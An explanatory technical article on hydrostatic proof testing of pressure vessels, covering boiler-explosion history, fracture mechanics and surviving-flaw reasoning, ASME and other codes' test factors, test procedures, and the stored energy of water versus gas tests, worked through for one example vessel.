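# Hydrostatic proof testing of pressure vessels and what surviving the test shows about flaws

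## What a proof test is and the fracture mechanics behind it

A pressure vessel is a closed container that holds gas or liquid at a pressure well above that of its surroundings. Steam boilers, gas cylinders, nuclear reactor vessels and the casings of solid-fuel rockets are all pressure vessels. If the wall gives way, the compressed contents expand and can throw heavy pieces of it a long way. To guard against this, testers carry out a proof test. They load the vessel above its service load before it enters service, and sometimes again during its life, and accept it if it survives without leaking, rupturing or deforming excessively. In a hydrostatic proof test, they fill the vessel with water and pump up the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a vessel that breaks during the test makes a loud noise and releases a flood of water but does not explode.

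The design pressure is the pressure the designer meant the vessel to hold. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) uses a related term, maximum allowable working pressure (MAWP), for the highest pressure at which an operator may run the vessel. The proof factor is the test pressure divided by the design pressure, so a vessel designed for 10 units and tested at 13 has a proof factor of 1.3. The required factor varies between engineering codes.

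A proof test loads the actual article that will go into service, including any flaws in its welds, to a level that could break it. A leak test finds holes at a modest pressure, so a vessel with a deep crack that has not yet come through the wall will pass. A burst test raises the pressure until the vessel breaks, which measures the true strength of one specimen but destroys it. In *Significant Issues in Proof Testing*, a review for NASA, Chell, McClung and colleagues (1994) count more than rupture as failure. They consider a rocket engine part to have failed if a crack comes through its wall and could let propellant seep between compartments, even if the crack then stops growing. They also list uses of proof testing beyond vessels, including bridges, pipelines, aircraft and the water pipes that feed hydroelectric turbines.

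### Boiler explosions and the first codes

Engineers pressure-tested boilers long before they had a theory of why boilers broke. After a deadly boiler explosion in London in 1815, a British parliamentary committee took evidence on steamboats. In 1817 it recommended that each boiler be inspected, pressure-tested, and fitted with two safety valves. Each valve was to be set to open at one third of the test pressure, which today would be called a proof factor of about three.

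In the United States, the demand for rules also came from steamboats. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852. In the eight months before the second law, seven steamboat boiler explosions killed more than seven hundred people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The new law required a yearly inspection of passenger steamers, including a hydrostatic test of the boilers. A contributor to Scientific American later wrote that comparatively few explosions had occurred since, but this was his impression rather than a count, and the act also introduced other safety measures.

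The worst steamboat disaster happened under this law, on 27 April 1865, when a boiler of the paddle steamer Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. Estimates of the dead range from 1,500 to over 1,800 (Budimir, 2025, *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history*). A few days earlier, repairers at Vicksburg had cut out a bulged section of the boiler and riveted a thinner plate in its place in about thirty hours (Thomson, 2013, *Learning from Ignorance*). Any test the boiler had passed before that repair did not cover the patch.

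The first American company to combine boiler insurance with inspection opened in Hartford, Connecticut, the following year, but explosions kept increasing. In March 1905, an old standby boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof, and 58 people died. An inspector had examined it the previous December, and officials blamed a hidden defect. A second explosion, at a shoe factory in Lynn in 1906, led Massachusetts to enact strict boiler rules in 1908. ASME formed a committee in 1911 and issued its first boiler code in 1914, which defined maximum allowable working pressure. Most of the United States and Canada later made that code law.

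By about 1970 the rate of boiler explosions in America had fallen almost to zero, although steam pressures had risen many times over. Thomson credits better steel, welding, operation and inspection as well as a better understanding of fracture, so the decline does not show how much pressure tests contributed on their own. For most of that time engineers learned from accidents. When a boiler passed its test, they knew it had no gross fault, but nobody could calculate what smaller faults might remain or how long those would stay harmless.

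### The stress in the wall

The calculations below all use the same example vessel, a welded steel cylinder with an inner radius of 1 m, a wall 50 mm thick, a volume of about 10 cubic metres and a design pressure of 8 megapascals (MPa), roughly 80 times atmospheric pressure.

Pressure inside a cylinder stretches the wall around its circumference, and engineers call the resulting stress the hoop stress. To find it, imagine the cylinder cut in half lengthwise. For each metre of length, the pressure p pushes the two halves apart with a force of p times the diameter, 2pr. Two strips of wall, each of thickness t, hold them together with a force of 2σt, where σ is the stress in the metal. The two forces balance, so

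σ = pr/t

For the example vessel this gives 8 × 1 / 0.05 = 160 MPa. The stress along the axis of a cylinder is half as large, here 80 MPa, so the direction of a crack matters. A crack that runs along the cylinder is perpendicular to the larger stress, which pulls it open. Davis, McElroy and colleagues, in *Proof Testing Aluminum and Titanium Thin-Walled Tubes for Aerospace Applications*, modelled only lengthwise cracks and left out those loaded by the axial stress alone.

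### Why cracks set the strength

Stress alone does not determine whether a vessel is safe. Vessels have broken at hoop stresses far below the yield strength of their steel, the stress at which the metal begins to stretch permanently. Srawley and Esgar, in *Investigation of Hydrotest Failure of Thiokol Chemical Corporation 260-Inch-Diameter SL-1 Motor Case*, describe one such vessel, a steel rocket motor case 260 inches (6.6 m) in diameter that failed in its hydrostatic test at 542 pounds per square inch (3.7 MPa). Guy, Mershon and Snyder (1971), in *The Use of Linear Elastic Fracture Mechanics in Viking Pressure Vessel Design*, cite a 260-inch case that broke at less than half of its design yield stress, from a small internal flaw beside a repair weld.

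Early calculations from the forces between atoms had made the puzzle look worse, since by those figures metals ought to be far stronger than they are. A. A. Griffith, an engineer at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, explained the gap in 1921. Real metal contains cracks, and its strength depends on the energy that a crack needs in order to advance. In the 1950s George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory recast the idea in a form that engineers could use at the drawing board. This is linear elastic fracture mechanics, and its central quantity is the stress intensity factor K, a measure of how severely a load strains the tip of a crack:

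K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress the wall would carry at that place without the crack, a is the depth of the crack, and Y is a shape factor near 1. Elastic theory gives an infinite stress at the tip of a perfectly sharp crack under any load, so the stress there is useless as a measure. K, which stays finite, describes how strongly the stress rises toward the tip and is measured in MPa√m.

The shape factor, Y, depends on the crack's length relative to its depth. *An Investigation of Low-Cycle Fatigue Failures Using Applied Fracture Mechanics* (Tiffany and Lorenz, 1964) uses Irwin's formula for surface flaws, which at modest stresses gives a Y of about 1.1 for a long shallow crack and about 0.7 for a semicircular one. A long crack is therefore worse than a short one of the same depth. Suppose the example vessel has a long surface crack 10 mm deep that runs lengthwise. At design pressure, K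 is 1.1 × 160 × √(π × 0.01), or about 31 MPa√m. Doubling the pressure would double K, but doubling the depth would raise it by only about 41 per cent, because K varies with the square root of depth.

The crack starts to run when K reaches the material's fracture toughness. Guy and colleagues describe measuring this limit by cutting surface cracks of many sizes into specimens of one titanium alloy and pulling each specimen until it breaks. Specimens with larger cracks break at lower stress, but a single value of K, about 62 MPa√m, fits all the failures below the yield stress, though not those above it. Because this value holds across the whole range of crack sizes, an engineer can apply a result from a small specimen to a large tank. The measured toughness also falls as the specimen gets thicker, until it levels off at a minimum that engineers treat as the property of the material. Specimens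 should therefore match the thickness of the vessel or be thick enough to give that minimum.

### Brittle and ductile failure

In a brittle failure, a crack spreads with hardly any stretching of the metal around it. Tiffany and Lorenz put the crack's top speed in steel and aluminium alloys at 5,000 to 6,000 feet per second (1,500 to 1,800 metres per second), fast enough for the crack to branch and the vessel to shatter. In a ductile failure, the metal yields and stretches first. This absorbs energy and slows the crack, so the vessel may split rather than shatter.

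K comes from elastic theory, but the metal just ahead of the crack yields, so K works best for brittle behaviour. The correction for yielding is very large for short cracks in tough materials, and *Criteria for crack extension in cylindrical pressure vessels* (1969) calls it uncertain as well. Engineers have since developed an elastic-plastic version of the theory for such cases.

Many steels can fail in either way, depending on temperature. Ferritic steels, the ordinary magnetic steels of boilers and reactor vessels, are tough when warm and brittle when cold, and the transition temperature marks the region below which they turn brittle. From 1961 the metallurgist Pellini combined this older knowledge with fracture mechanics and drew the result as a diagram. It shows that a small sharp flaw lowers the stress at which cold steel breaks, and that larger flaws lower it further. AFGROW's *Description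 of the Proof Test Method*, a chapter of an online handbook on damage-tolerant aircraft, adds that the toughness of most aluminium alloys barely changes with temperature in this way. In a proof test of a steel vessel, the water temperature therefore matters as well as the pressure.

### How cracks grow

A crack whose K is below the toughness does not spread suddenly, but it may still grow slowly. In fatigue, repeated loading extends the crack a little with each cycle. Two Comet airliners, whose cabins were in effect thin aluminium pressure vessels, broke up in the air in 1954 after about a thousand pressure cycles each, from cracks that began at the corner of a window. A steady load can also extend a crack if the surrounding fluid corrodes the metal, a process called stress corrosion. At high temperature, a crack can also grow through creep, the slow deformation of metal under steady stress.

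Under steady load, a crack does not grow if K stays below a threshold, however long the load lasts. This threshold depends on the fluid in the tank. For a titanium alloy, Guy and colleagues give a threshold of 83 per cent of the fracture toughness with the rocket oxidiser nitrogen tetroxide, but less than a quarter of the toughness with methanol. The same tank with the same crack could therefore be safe for years with one liquid and break with the other, and examining the wall beforehand would not reveal the difference.

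### What survival implies

According to Chell and colleagues, engineers before 1959 used proof tests to expose bad material and workmanship, but had no quantitative account of what a pass meant for later service. That year, engineers first applied linear elastic fracture mechanics to the question, and Tiffany and Masters later reported the method in *Applied Fracture Mechanics* (1965). The work arose from rocketry, where designers had turned to strong, light and rather brittle metals. A symposium in February 1959 included a paper on the submarine-launched Polaris missile, *Causes of Hydrotest Failures in Polaris Motor Chambers*. Tiffany and Lorenz set out the whole argument in their report of May 1964, earlier than the 1965 date given in AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations*, which credits the idea to Tiffany and Masters.

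A crack runs and breaks the vessel wall if its K reaches the toughness under the test pressure. If the vessel survives, every crack still in it must therefore be smaller than the size that would just have failed, and that size is the largest surviving flaw. The pressure is lower in service, so a crack has to be deeper before it runs. The critical flaw size is the depth at which a crack would run under the most severe service load. The safe life is the time or number of cycles a crack needs to grow from the largest surviving flaw to the critical flaw size.

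The largest flaw that could survive the test is a calculated worst case. Chell and colleagues stress that it may not exist in the vessel, and most vessels that pass presumably contain nothing near it. But a vessel that passes can still contain a large crack. The steam drum of Cockenzie power station in Scotland weighed 164 tonnes and had a steel wall 141 mm thick. It survived six pressure tests, including four cycles to about 4,100 pounds per square inch (psi), about 1.5 times its maximum normal operating pressure. In the seventh test, on 6 May 1966, it broke at about 3,980 psi. Thomson reports a crack 33 cm long and 9 cm deep beside a replaced nozzle. Heat had tarnished the crack's surfaces, so it had formed during manufacture, before any of the tests, yet inspectors had found the welds clear.

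The drum broke at a pressure 3 per cent below the peak it had already survived. By the formula for K, this would happen if the crack had deepened by about 6 per cent in the meantime, or some 5 mm on a depth of 90 mm. It would also happen if the steel was 3 per cent less tough on the day of the failure, when the water was at about 8 °C. Thomson's account does not establish which occurred. In either case, the drum had passed the earlier tests with a crack close to the largest it could withstand, so those passes gave almost no margin for the next loading.

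The argument holds even where the metal is poor. If a weld is less tough than the laboratory specimens, an engineer who uses the specimen value will overestimate the largest flaw that could have survived the test. But the critical flaw at operating pressure is also smaller than the specimen value predicts, by the same proportion, so the ratio of the two sizes does not change. Guy and colleagues made this point for the tanks of the Viking spacecraft, which had to stay under pressure all the way to Mars.

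A proof test shows less about flaws in very tough metal. Large cracks survive the test, some after tearing a little without breaking through, so it sets only a loose limit on flaw size, and a simple inspection may find smaller cracks more cheaply. Chell and colleagues make this point, but they also report that the engine maker Rocketdyne had proof-tested ductile parts through several load cycles and found that the survivors did better in service, which does not fit this reasoning. They think only a statistical treatment of a whole population of parts with cracks of different sizes can explain the benefit.

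Tiffany and Lorenz tested directly whether data from small specimens apply to real vessels. They made six steel tanks, 17 inches (43 cm) across, and cut flaws of known size into the walls. They burst two of the tanks and loaded the other four repeatedly until a crack reached critical size, then compared the number of cycles with the number they had predicted from small specimens of the same steel. They concluded that the specimen data did apply to pressure vessels. The trial was small, used artificial flaws in a single steel, and deliberately excluded corrosion.

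## Setting the test pressure

Codes for ordinary boilers and pressure vessels set the test pressure at a fixed multiple of the working pressure for every vessel of a given class, usually with a correction for temperature. A more complicated method would be to decide what size of crack the test must rule out, then use fracture mechanics to calculate the pressure that would break a vessel containing a crack of that size.

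### The ASME rule

Section VIII, Division 1 of ASME's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code covers general industrial vessels, and its paragraph UG-99 sets the hydrostatic test. Lower, Oland and Rose (2022), in *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition*, compared two editions of the code for the US Department of Transportation and give the rule as it stood in 2021. At every point in the vessel, the test pressure must be at least

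1.3 × MAWP × (S at test temperature / S at design temperature)

S is the allowable stress, the highest stress that ASME permits in a design for a given material and temperature. US Coast Guard regulations use the same factor and ratio.

The example vessel has an MAWP equal to its design pressure of 8 MPa. If it runs near room temperature, the ratio of the two values of S is 1, so the minimum test pressure is 1.3 × 8 = 10.4 MPa. This raises the hoop stress from 160 to 208 MPa.

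The ratio matters when the vessel will run hot, because steel loses strength as it heats up and the test takes place cold. Suppose a steel has an allowable stress of 160 MPa at the design temperature and 200 MPa at the test temperature. The ratio is 1.25, so the minimum test pressure rises to 13 MPa and the hoop stress in the test is 260 MPa. That is 1.3 times the cold steel's allowable stress, just as 208 MPa was 1.3 times the working stress in the first case. Without the correction, the hoop stress in the test would be only 1.04 times the cold steel's allowable stress.

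When a vessel contains several materials with different ratios, UG-99 uses the lowest, because a higher one could overload the part that gains the least strength from being cold. If the shell of the hot vessel has a ratio of 1.25 but a nozzle has a ratio of 1.10, the minimum test pressure drops to 11.4 MPa. The shell then reaches 229 MPa, or 1.14 times its cold allowable stress, so it is tested less severely than it would be on its own. The 2021 edition leaves bolts out of this comparison unless the test would load them beyond 90 per cent of their yield strength. If bolts were always included, a bolt steel that keeps its strength well when hot would lower the test pressure for the whole vessel.

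The manufacturer and the buyer can also agree on a higher test pressure. For each part of the vessel, the designer calculates the highest pressure the code would permit at the test temperature, using the full thickness of the new wall, including the corrosion allowance, which is extra metal the designer expects to rust away in service. The designer then multiplies that pressure by 1.3 and subtracts the pressure from the weight of the water above the part. The lowest result becomes the test pressure at the top of the vessel.

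The margin provided by the standard test also shrinks as corrosion uses up the allowance. If the example vessel loses 3 mm of its 50 mm wall, its hoop stress at design pressure rises to 170 MPa. The test stress of 208 MPa on the new wall is only 1.22 times that.

### The change from 1.5 to 1.3

The factor in UG-99 was 1.5 until ASME lowered it in the 1999 addenda to the code, which also changed how ASME sets allowable stress. Below the temperatures at which creep matters, the allowable stress had been the lower of a quarter of the tensile strength (the highest stress a specimen bears before it breaks) and two thirds of the yield strength. The addenda reduced the divisor on tensile strength from 4.0 to 3.5. The limits based on yield and creep stayed the same, according to *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), the newsletter The Hendrix Group Reporter's summary of an article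 in ASME's magazine.

If tensile strength sets the example vessel's allowable stress and the designer uses the full allowable stress, the old rules would have required a 57 mm wall instead of 50 mm, with a working stress of 140 MPa. Testers would have raised the pressure to 12 MPa, giving a hoop stress of 210 MPa. Under the new rules, they test the thinner vessel at 10.4 MPa, which gives 208 MPa. For vessels designed this way, the test stress fell from 1.5/4.0 = 0.375 of the tensile strength to 1.3/3.5 = 0.371, a difference of about one per cent.

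An engineer in *1998 Section VIII hydrotest pressure*, a thread on an engineering forum, explains that the new factor comes from scaling 1.5 by 3.5/4.0, which gives 1.31, rounded to 1.3. He calculates that for SA-516 Grade 70, a common vessel steel, the test stress fell only from 26.25 to 26 thousand psi (181 to 179 MPa).

That reasoning fails for materials in which yield strength sets the allowable stress. Their allowable stress stayed at two thirds of yield, so reducing the test factor from 1.5 to 1.3 lowered the test stress from the full yield strength to about 87 per cent of it. For some other materials, the old rules based the allowable stress on tensile strength and the new ones base it on yield. A typical annealed stainless steel, for example, has a minimum yield strength of 205 MPa and a minimum tensile strength of 515 MPa, and its test stress fell from 94 to 87 per cent of yield.

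Even where the test stress barely changed, the working stress rose by about 14 per cent. The two stresses are therefore closer together, so a crack that just survives the test needs to grow less before it causes failure at the working stress.

The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) presents the technical case for the change. It contains two reports by Upitis and Mokhtarian, the first of which recommended the reduction to 3.5. ASME had set the factor of 4.0 in the 1950s, and the report lists the improvements in the code since then. Its evidence includes burst tests, records of failures, toughness requirements, better materials and welding, and the margins in other countries' codes. ASME first allowed the lower factor through two code cases, which are special rulings, and then wrote it into Division 1 from 1 July 1999. The committee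 for power boilers used the same report to make the same reduction. All of this evidence concerns the design factor. The test factor followed from the design factor by proportion, so changing it required no separate finding about which flaws a test at 1.3 would expose.

The second report discussed going further and led to proposals for factors as low as 1.8 in Division 2, ASME's alternative rules for vessels with more detailed design analysis.

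Regulators of older vessels had a more limited objection. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board expected owners to use the new stress values to justify higher pressures, or to keep using vessels whose walls had worn thin. Its *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations* prohibits using a higher stress value for a vessel than the code allowed when the vessel was built. The board reaffirmed this rule unanimously in March 2007. The rule is consistent with the case for the new values, which relied on improvements in steel and welding that a vessel from 1960 lacks.

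The same difficulty arises when an older vessel needs another pressure test. In the forum thread, akdale was altering a tanker built to the earlier rules, and the owner's inspector agreed to a test at 1.3 times the MAWP. The engineer who replied said that in theory this is too low. For the common steel in his example, it would produce a stress of 22.75 thousand psi (157 MPa), 13 per cent below that of the original factory test.

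### How the codes compare

The table gives the minimum hydrostatic test pressure under several codes, with the resulting pressure for a vessel designed for 8 MPa at room temperature. The figures for Sections I and VIII come from the 2021 edition. ASME publishes a new edition every two years, so a designer has to check the one in force.

| Code | Minimum test pressure | At 8 MPa, cold |
|---|---|---|
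| ASME Section I, power boilers | 1.5 × MAWP | 12.0 MPa |
| ASME Section VIII, Division 1 | 1.3 × MAWP × lowest stress ratio | 10.4 MPa |
| ASME Section VIII, Division 2 | 1.25 × MAWP × stress ratio | 10.0 MPa |
| ASME Section III, Class 1 nuclear components | 1.25 × design pressure | 10.0 MPa |
| EU Pressure Equipment Directive | The greater of 1.43 × maximum allowable pressure and 1.25 × the most severe service loading, allowing for temperature | 11.4 MPa |
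| US transport tanks | 1.5 × (design pressure + head of contents) | 12.0 MPa plus head |
| US seamless steel gas cylinders (type 3AA) | 5/3 × service pressure | 13.3 MPa |

The European rule has two parts because it treats cold and hot vessels differently. For a cold vessel, 1.43 times the pressure is always the greater value. The other part gives the greater value when the steel's allowable stress is more than about 14 per cent higher at the test temperature than in service. For the hot version of the example vessel, which has an allowable-stress ratio of 1.25, it gives 12.5 MPa.

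The tank rule, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Inspection and testing* (2024), adds one atmosphere to the sum if a vacuum surrounds the tank, and requires twice the design pressure for certain heat-treated steels. A gas cylinder's service pressure is its pressure at 21 °C. Hot weather can raise the actual pressure considerably, so part of the factor of 5/3 covers conditions in ordinary use.

A test at a higher multiple can be less severe, because the codes also differ in the working stress they allow. At a working stress of two thirds of yield, a multiple of 1.25 takes the wall to 83 per cent of yield and a multiple of 1.43 takes it to 95 per cent. A boiler designed to work at half of yield reaches only 75 per cent at a multiple of 1.5.

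In *Pipeline Safety* (2021), PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, revised its test factor for pressure vessels to match industry standards, more than twenty years after ASME changed its own.

### What limits the pressure from above

The first limit is yielding of the whole wall, which would leave the vessel permanently swollen. Section I therefore caps the average stress through the wall at 90 per cent of yield during the test, and Section VIII, Division 2 caps it at 95 per cent. If the example vessel's steel yields at 400 MPa, these caps allow pressures of up to 18 and 19 MPa, far above the required minimum.

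Division 1 sets no upper limit on the test pressure. Its only safeguard is that an inspector may reject a vessel that the test has visibly distorted. The minimum test pressure does not visibly distort a sound wall, even with the correction for a hot design, because 1.3 times a cold allowable stress of two thirds of yield is only 87 per cent of yield. But a tester may go higher, and Lower and colleagues point out that a vessel working at two thirds of yield will yield throughout its wall if the test pressure exceeds 1.5 times the MAWP.

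When a vessel's working stress is high, the minimum test pressure can stress the wall beyond the permitted maximum. Section I requires a test pressure of at least 1.5 times the MAWP. At a working stress of two thirds of yield, this would take the wall to its full yield strength, above the limit of 90 per cent. A boiler designer therefore has to keep the working stress to no more than 60 per cent of yield so that the test can meet both requirements.

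The same problem arose in Division 2 when ASME adopted the European factor of 1.43 for its 2007 edition. A vessel designed to the full allowable stress of two thirds of yield would reach 95.3 per cent of yield in the test, just over the 95 per cent cap, so it had no permissible test pressure. Testers also need some room between the minimum test pressure and the cap because they can't control a pump exactly. In 2019 the committee returned to 1.25 because it judged the higher factor too burdensome for vessels that would never go to Europe. Buyers can still ask for the European test.

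Where the wall changes shape, such as at the edge of a flat end, the pressure bends the metal as well as stretching it, and the stress is highest at the surface. The surface can yield a little while the metal beneath it still holds, so Division 2 sets a separate, higher limit for the calculated stress there. The limit is 1.43 times the yield strength where the average stress is no more than two thirds of yield, and it falls to about the yield strength as the average stress approaches its own cap.

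Other parts may reach their limits before the shell does. Flanges can bend, and bolts can stretch until the joint leaks. The supports must also carry the weight of the water. The example vessel holds about 10 tonnes of water, more than the roughly 8 tonnes of steel in its cylindrical wall. If the vessel is meant for gas, its supports will not carry that much weight in service. UG-99 requires the designer to consider every load that may exist during the test. If a vessel or its supports cannot safely bear the water's weight, the code permits a test with gas at a lower multiple.

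The weight of the water adds about 0.1 MPa of pressure for every 10 m of depth. In the example vessel, which would stand a little over 3 m tall, this adds a negligible 0.03 MPa at the bottom. In a distillation column 50 m tall, it adds 0.49 MPa. If the column has an MAWP of 1 MPa, a test at 1.3 MPa at the top puts 1.79 MPa on the bottom. The rule applies at every point, so the top must reach 1.3 MPa even though this puts more pressure on the bottom. A gauge at the bottom therefore has to read 1.79 MPa.

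### What the multiple was chosen to show

Lower and colleagues say the test is mainly meant to confirm that the vessel is properly built and has a substantial margin over its working pressure. The test also finds leaks, and it can reveal gross deformation caused by a design mistake, poor material or a bad weld. It does not measure the vessel's bursting pressure. As they observe, the multiples used to set the test pressure differ between codes and editions, and within one edition they are lower for gas than for water, which would make no sense if the multiple measured bursting strength.

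ASME has a separate procedure for finding the strength of a part whose shape the design formulas don't cover. The maker tests a full-size sample, sometimes until it bursts, and calculates the MAWP from the result. ASME calls this a proof test and calls the routine test in UG-99 a hydrostatic test. Under Section I, the maker may not sell the sample for service after this proof test.

The multiple also keeps the test pressure above the highest pressure expected in service. Under Division 1, relief valves must keep the pressure at or below 1.21 times the MAWP, even if fire heats the vessel. For the example vessel, that limit is 9.7 MPa, compared with a test pressure of 10.4 MPa. Lower and colleagues conclude that the pressure in service will never exceed the test pressure. This is true if the valves work, but a fire also makes the wall hotter and weaker than it was during the test.

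Only a large error in thickness or material would make the wall of the example vessel yield in the test. At 10.4 MPa, a wall with a yield strength of 400 MPa would have to be as thin as 26 mm to yield, about half of what the drawing specifies. At the correct thickness, the steel's yield strength would have to be as low as 208 MPa. The test might catch a maker who mistook one plate for another or used the wrong alloy, but a wall 5 mm too thin would pass. The test is more sensitive for a vessel that works at two thirds of its yield strength, because a wall only 14 per cent too thin would yield.

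A vessel that holds a vacuum can buckle inward because the atmosphere presses on it from outside. UG-99 accepts a test with pressure inside the vessel, at 1.3 times the external design pressure. This loads the wall in the opposite direction, so it can open a crack or reveal a leak, but it does not show whether the vessel would buckle. The 2021 edition also accepts a test under vacuum, together with a leak test.

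None of these purposes required calculating a flaw size. The formula in UG-99 contains a pressure and two allowable stresses, but no term for fracture toughness or crack depth. Two vessels of the same design in steels of equal strength therefore get the same test pressure, even if one steel is twice as tough and its vessel could pass with a crack four times as deep. To find out what a pass implies about cracks, an engineer has to start from the pressure the code requires and calculate the flaw size from it.

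## Running the test with water or with gas

Testers can bring a vessel to its test pressure with either water or gas, and the stress in the wall is the same at a given pressure. They use water whenever they can, because compressed gas stores several hundred times as much energy and releases it if the vessel breaks. Much of the test procedure is designed to keep the stored energy low and people away from the vessel.

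### The procedure with water

The Asia Industrial Gases Association's *Guideline for Pressure Testing of Field-Installed Piping and Equipment* (2024) describes the steps for testing on site. Workshops that test new vessels have their own procedures but follow much the same sequence.

Testers first close the openings with blank covers and remove or isolate any relief valves and instruments that cannot take the test pressure. They then fit a temporary relief valve that opens at no more than 10 per cent above the test pressure. Argonne National Laboratory's *Compilation of Pressure-related Incident Summaries* (2016) describes a 2014 gas test at Los Alamos in which a plug in the outlet of a relief valve stopped the valve from working, and the pressure reached about 750 psi (5.2 MPa) against a limit of 250 psi. The hoses and fittings of the test rig can also fail. Operations Engineer's *The proper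 way to do pressure testing* reports that an inspector lost a leg in 2018 after a hose broke away from a test station.

Next, the testers fill the vessel with clean water and leave vents open at its high points until all the air has escaped. For stainless steel, the guideline limits chloride in the water to 50 parts per million, because chloride can cause stress corrosion cracking.

The water and the steel then need time to reach the same temperature. Water expands more than steel when warmed, so in a full, closed vessel even a small temperature change alters the pressure. In the example vessel at about 20 °C, each degree of warming adds roughly a quarter of a megapascal, so four degrees would open the relief valve. The steel must also be warm enough not to be brittle.

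The testers first check for large leaks at no more than 170 kPa, then raise the pressure in stages to the MAWP. Before they go higher, everyone moves to a safe distance or behind a barrier. Bringing the example vessel to 10.4 MPa takes only about 70 litres of extra water. About 50 litres make up for the compression of the water already inside, and the other 20 fill the space created as the steel stretches.

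The testers hold the pressure long enough for slow leaks to show. In *Pressure Testing*, a talk to American boiler and pressure vessel inspectors, Lower (2024) recommends longer holds for thicker material and says inspectors should examine the vessel at or below its MAWP, not at the test pressure. For the example vessel, the testers would reduce the pressure from 10.4 to 8 MPa before anyone approached. The wall has carried the higher stress by then, and a leak that opened at 10.4 MPa will usually still drip at 8 MPa.

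After the inspection, the testers release the remaining pressure, open a vent and drain the water. They may then blow warm, dry gas through the vessel to dry it, since leftover water can corrode metal, freeze or react with the contents. Without an adequate vent, draining creates a vacuum that holds the water back. This happened at an American factory on 4 March 2005, when workers were draining a small stainless steel vessel after its water test. They decided to force the water out with compressed air, which put the vessel under gas pressure. SAFTENG's *Vessel Pressure Testing Fatality (Hydrostatic and Pneumatic)* records the case as a fatality.

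### What counts as failure

A leak shows as drops or a damp patch on the outside, usually at a weld or joint. The guideline advises against testing in rain or fog, since a wet surface can hide a small leak. Lower allows no leakage during the inspection except at temporary closures and seals, which will not be there in service. Testers must direct water from these closures and seals away so that it does not hide a leak elsewhere.

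A falling pressure reading can also reveal a leak if the pump is shut off. The example vessel would lose about 0.15 MPa for each litre of water that escaped. Cooling by a little over half a degree would lower the pressure by the same amount, so testers have to correct for temperature before they conclude there is a leak.

A rupture is obvious without instruments, but permanent expansion has to be measured unless it is large, because a sound vessel also swells during the test. The circumference of the example vessel grows by about 6 mm at 10.4 MPa and should return to its original length when the pressure is released. Any remaining growth means that part of the wall has yielded.

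For gas cylinders, testers measure this expansion directly. They seal the cylinder in a jacket full of water and pressurise the cylinder, which swells and pushes water out of the jacket into a calibrated tube. When they release the pressure, most of the water flows back. The amount left in the tube gives the permanent expansion, and the cylinder fails if this exceeds the limit in the regulations. Large vessels do not fit in a jacket, so inspectors look for visible distortion or compare measurements from before and after the test.

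### How much energy the vessel stores

When a vessel full of compressed gas breaks, the gas expands until it reaches atmospheric pressure, pushing on everything around it. ASME's *Stored Energy Calculations for Pneumatic Pressure Test* (2008), part of its PCC-2 standard on repairing pressure equipment, gives the energy as

E = [PV / (k − 1)] × [1 − (Pₐ/P)^((k − 1)/k)]

Here P is the test pressure and Pₐ is atmospheric pressure, both measured from a vacuum, and V is the volume of the vessel. The ratio of specific heats, k, describes how a gas cools as it expands and is 1.4 for air. The first bracket is the thermal energy of the compressed gas. The second is the fraction of that energy the gas releases if it expands too fast to absorb heat from its surroundings.

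ASME's usual pressure for a gas test is 1.1 times the MAWP, which is 8.8 MPa for the example vessel, or 8.9 MPa measured from a vacuum. The first bracket is then 8.9 × 10 / 0.4, or about 222 megajoules (MJ). The second is 0.72, so the stored energy is about 160 MJ, equal to 38 kg of TNT by ASME's conversion.

Water gives back far less because it has hardly been squeezed. For moderate pressures, Jefferson Lab's *ES&H Manual*, the safety manual of an American physics laboratory, gives

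E = ½VyP²

where y is the compressibility, the fraction by which the liquid shrinks for each unit of pressure. For water at room temperature, y is about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pascal. At 10.4 MPa, the 10 cubic metres of water in the example vessel shrink by about 0.048 cubic metres. The pressure rises steadily from zero as this happens, so the average is 5.2 MPa, and 5.2 × 0.048 gives about 0.25 MJ.

The air therefore stores about 640 times as much energy as the water, although its pressure is lower. Counting the energy in the stretched steel, about another 0.1 MJ in the water test, reduces the ratio to about 450. The magazine Chemical Engineering gives a rougher ratio of 200 for tests at around 100 times atmospheric pressure, which would still make gas much more dangerous.

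*NCNR Pressure Vessel Stored Energy Limit Calculation*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the stored energy of an ordinary compressed gas cylinder as 1.3 MJ and that of the air tank on a 50-gallon workshop compressor as 0.2 MJ. The example vessel would hold as much energy as 120 gas cylinders when tested with air, and about as much as one compressor tank when tested with water. Even the water test exceeds 0.1 MJ, the level above which Jefferson Lab requires a special written procedure.

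The same formulas show why testers must vent the air. If they leave a tenth of the example vessel unfilled, that cubic metre of air shrinks to about 10 litres by the time the pressure reaches 10.4 MPa, but it stores 0.19 MJ, three quarters as much as all the water. The air can also throw a loose cover much harder, because it keeps pushing as it expands to many times its compressed volume, whereas the water loses all its pressure once it has expanded by half a per cent.

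Trapped air can make water dangerous even at low pressure. In 2015, at the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory in Florida, water at about 325 psi (2.2 MPa) leaked past a valve and compressed the air in a closed pipe. When two technicians loosened the end cover, it blew off and one of them died. Argonne's compilation lists the stored energy as 1.4 million foot-pounds (1.9 MJ). That is more than seven times the energy of the water in the example vessel, at about a fifth of the pressure, although the accident happened during construction work rather than a pressure test.

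### When testers use gas

Some vessels cannot be tested with water. ASME's paragraph UG-100 allows a gas test in two cases, reproduced in Engineers Edge's *Hydrostatic Pressure Tests ASME Pressure Vessels*. The first is a vessel whose design or supports cannot safely carry the weight of the water. The second is a vessel that is hard to dry and will hold something that cannot tolerate traces of water. Where possible, the maker must already have tested the parts of this second kind of vessel with water. Lower adds equipment with an internal lining that the test liquid could damage. Very cold systems are a common example of equipment that must be dry, since leftover water would freeze and could block a pipe or damage a valve.

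The minimum pressure for a gas test is 1.1 × MAWP, multiplied by the same ratio of allowable stresses as in a water test. The lower factor does little to reduce the danger. Air at 1.3 times the design pressure would store about 193 MJ in the example vessel, and testing at 1.1 times would reduce that by only a sixth.

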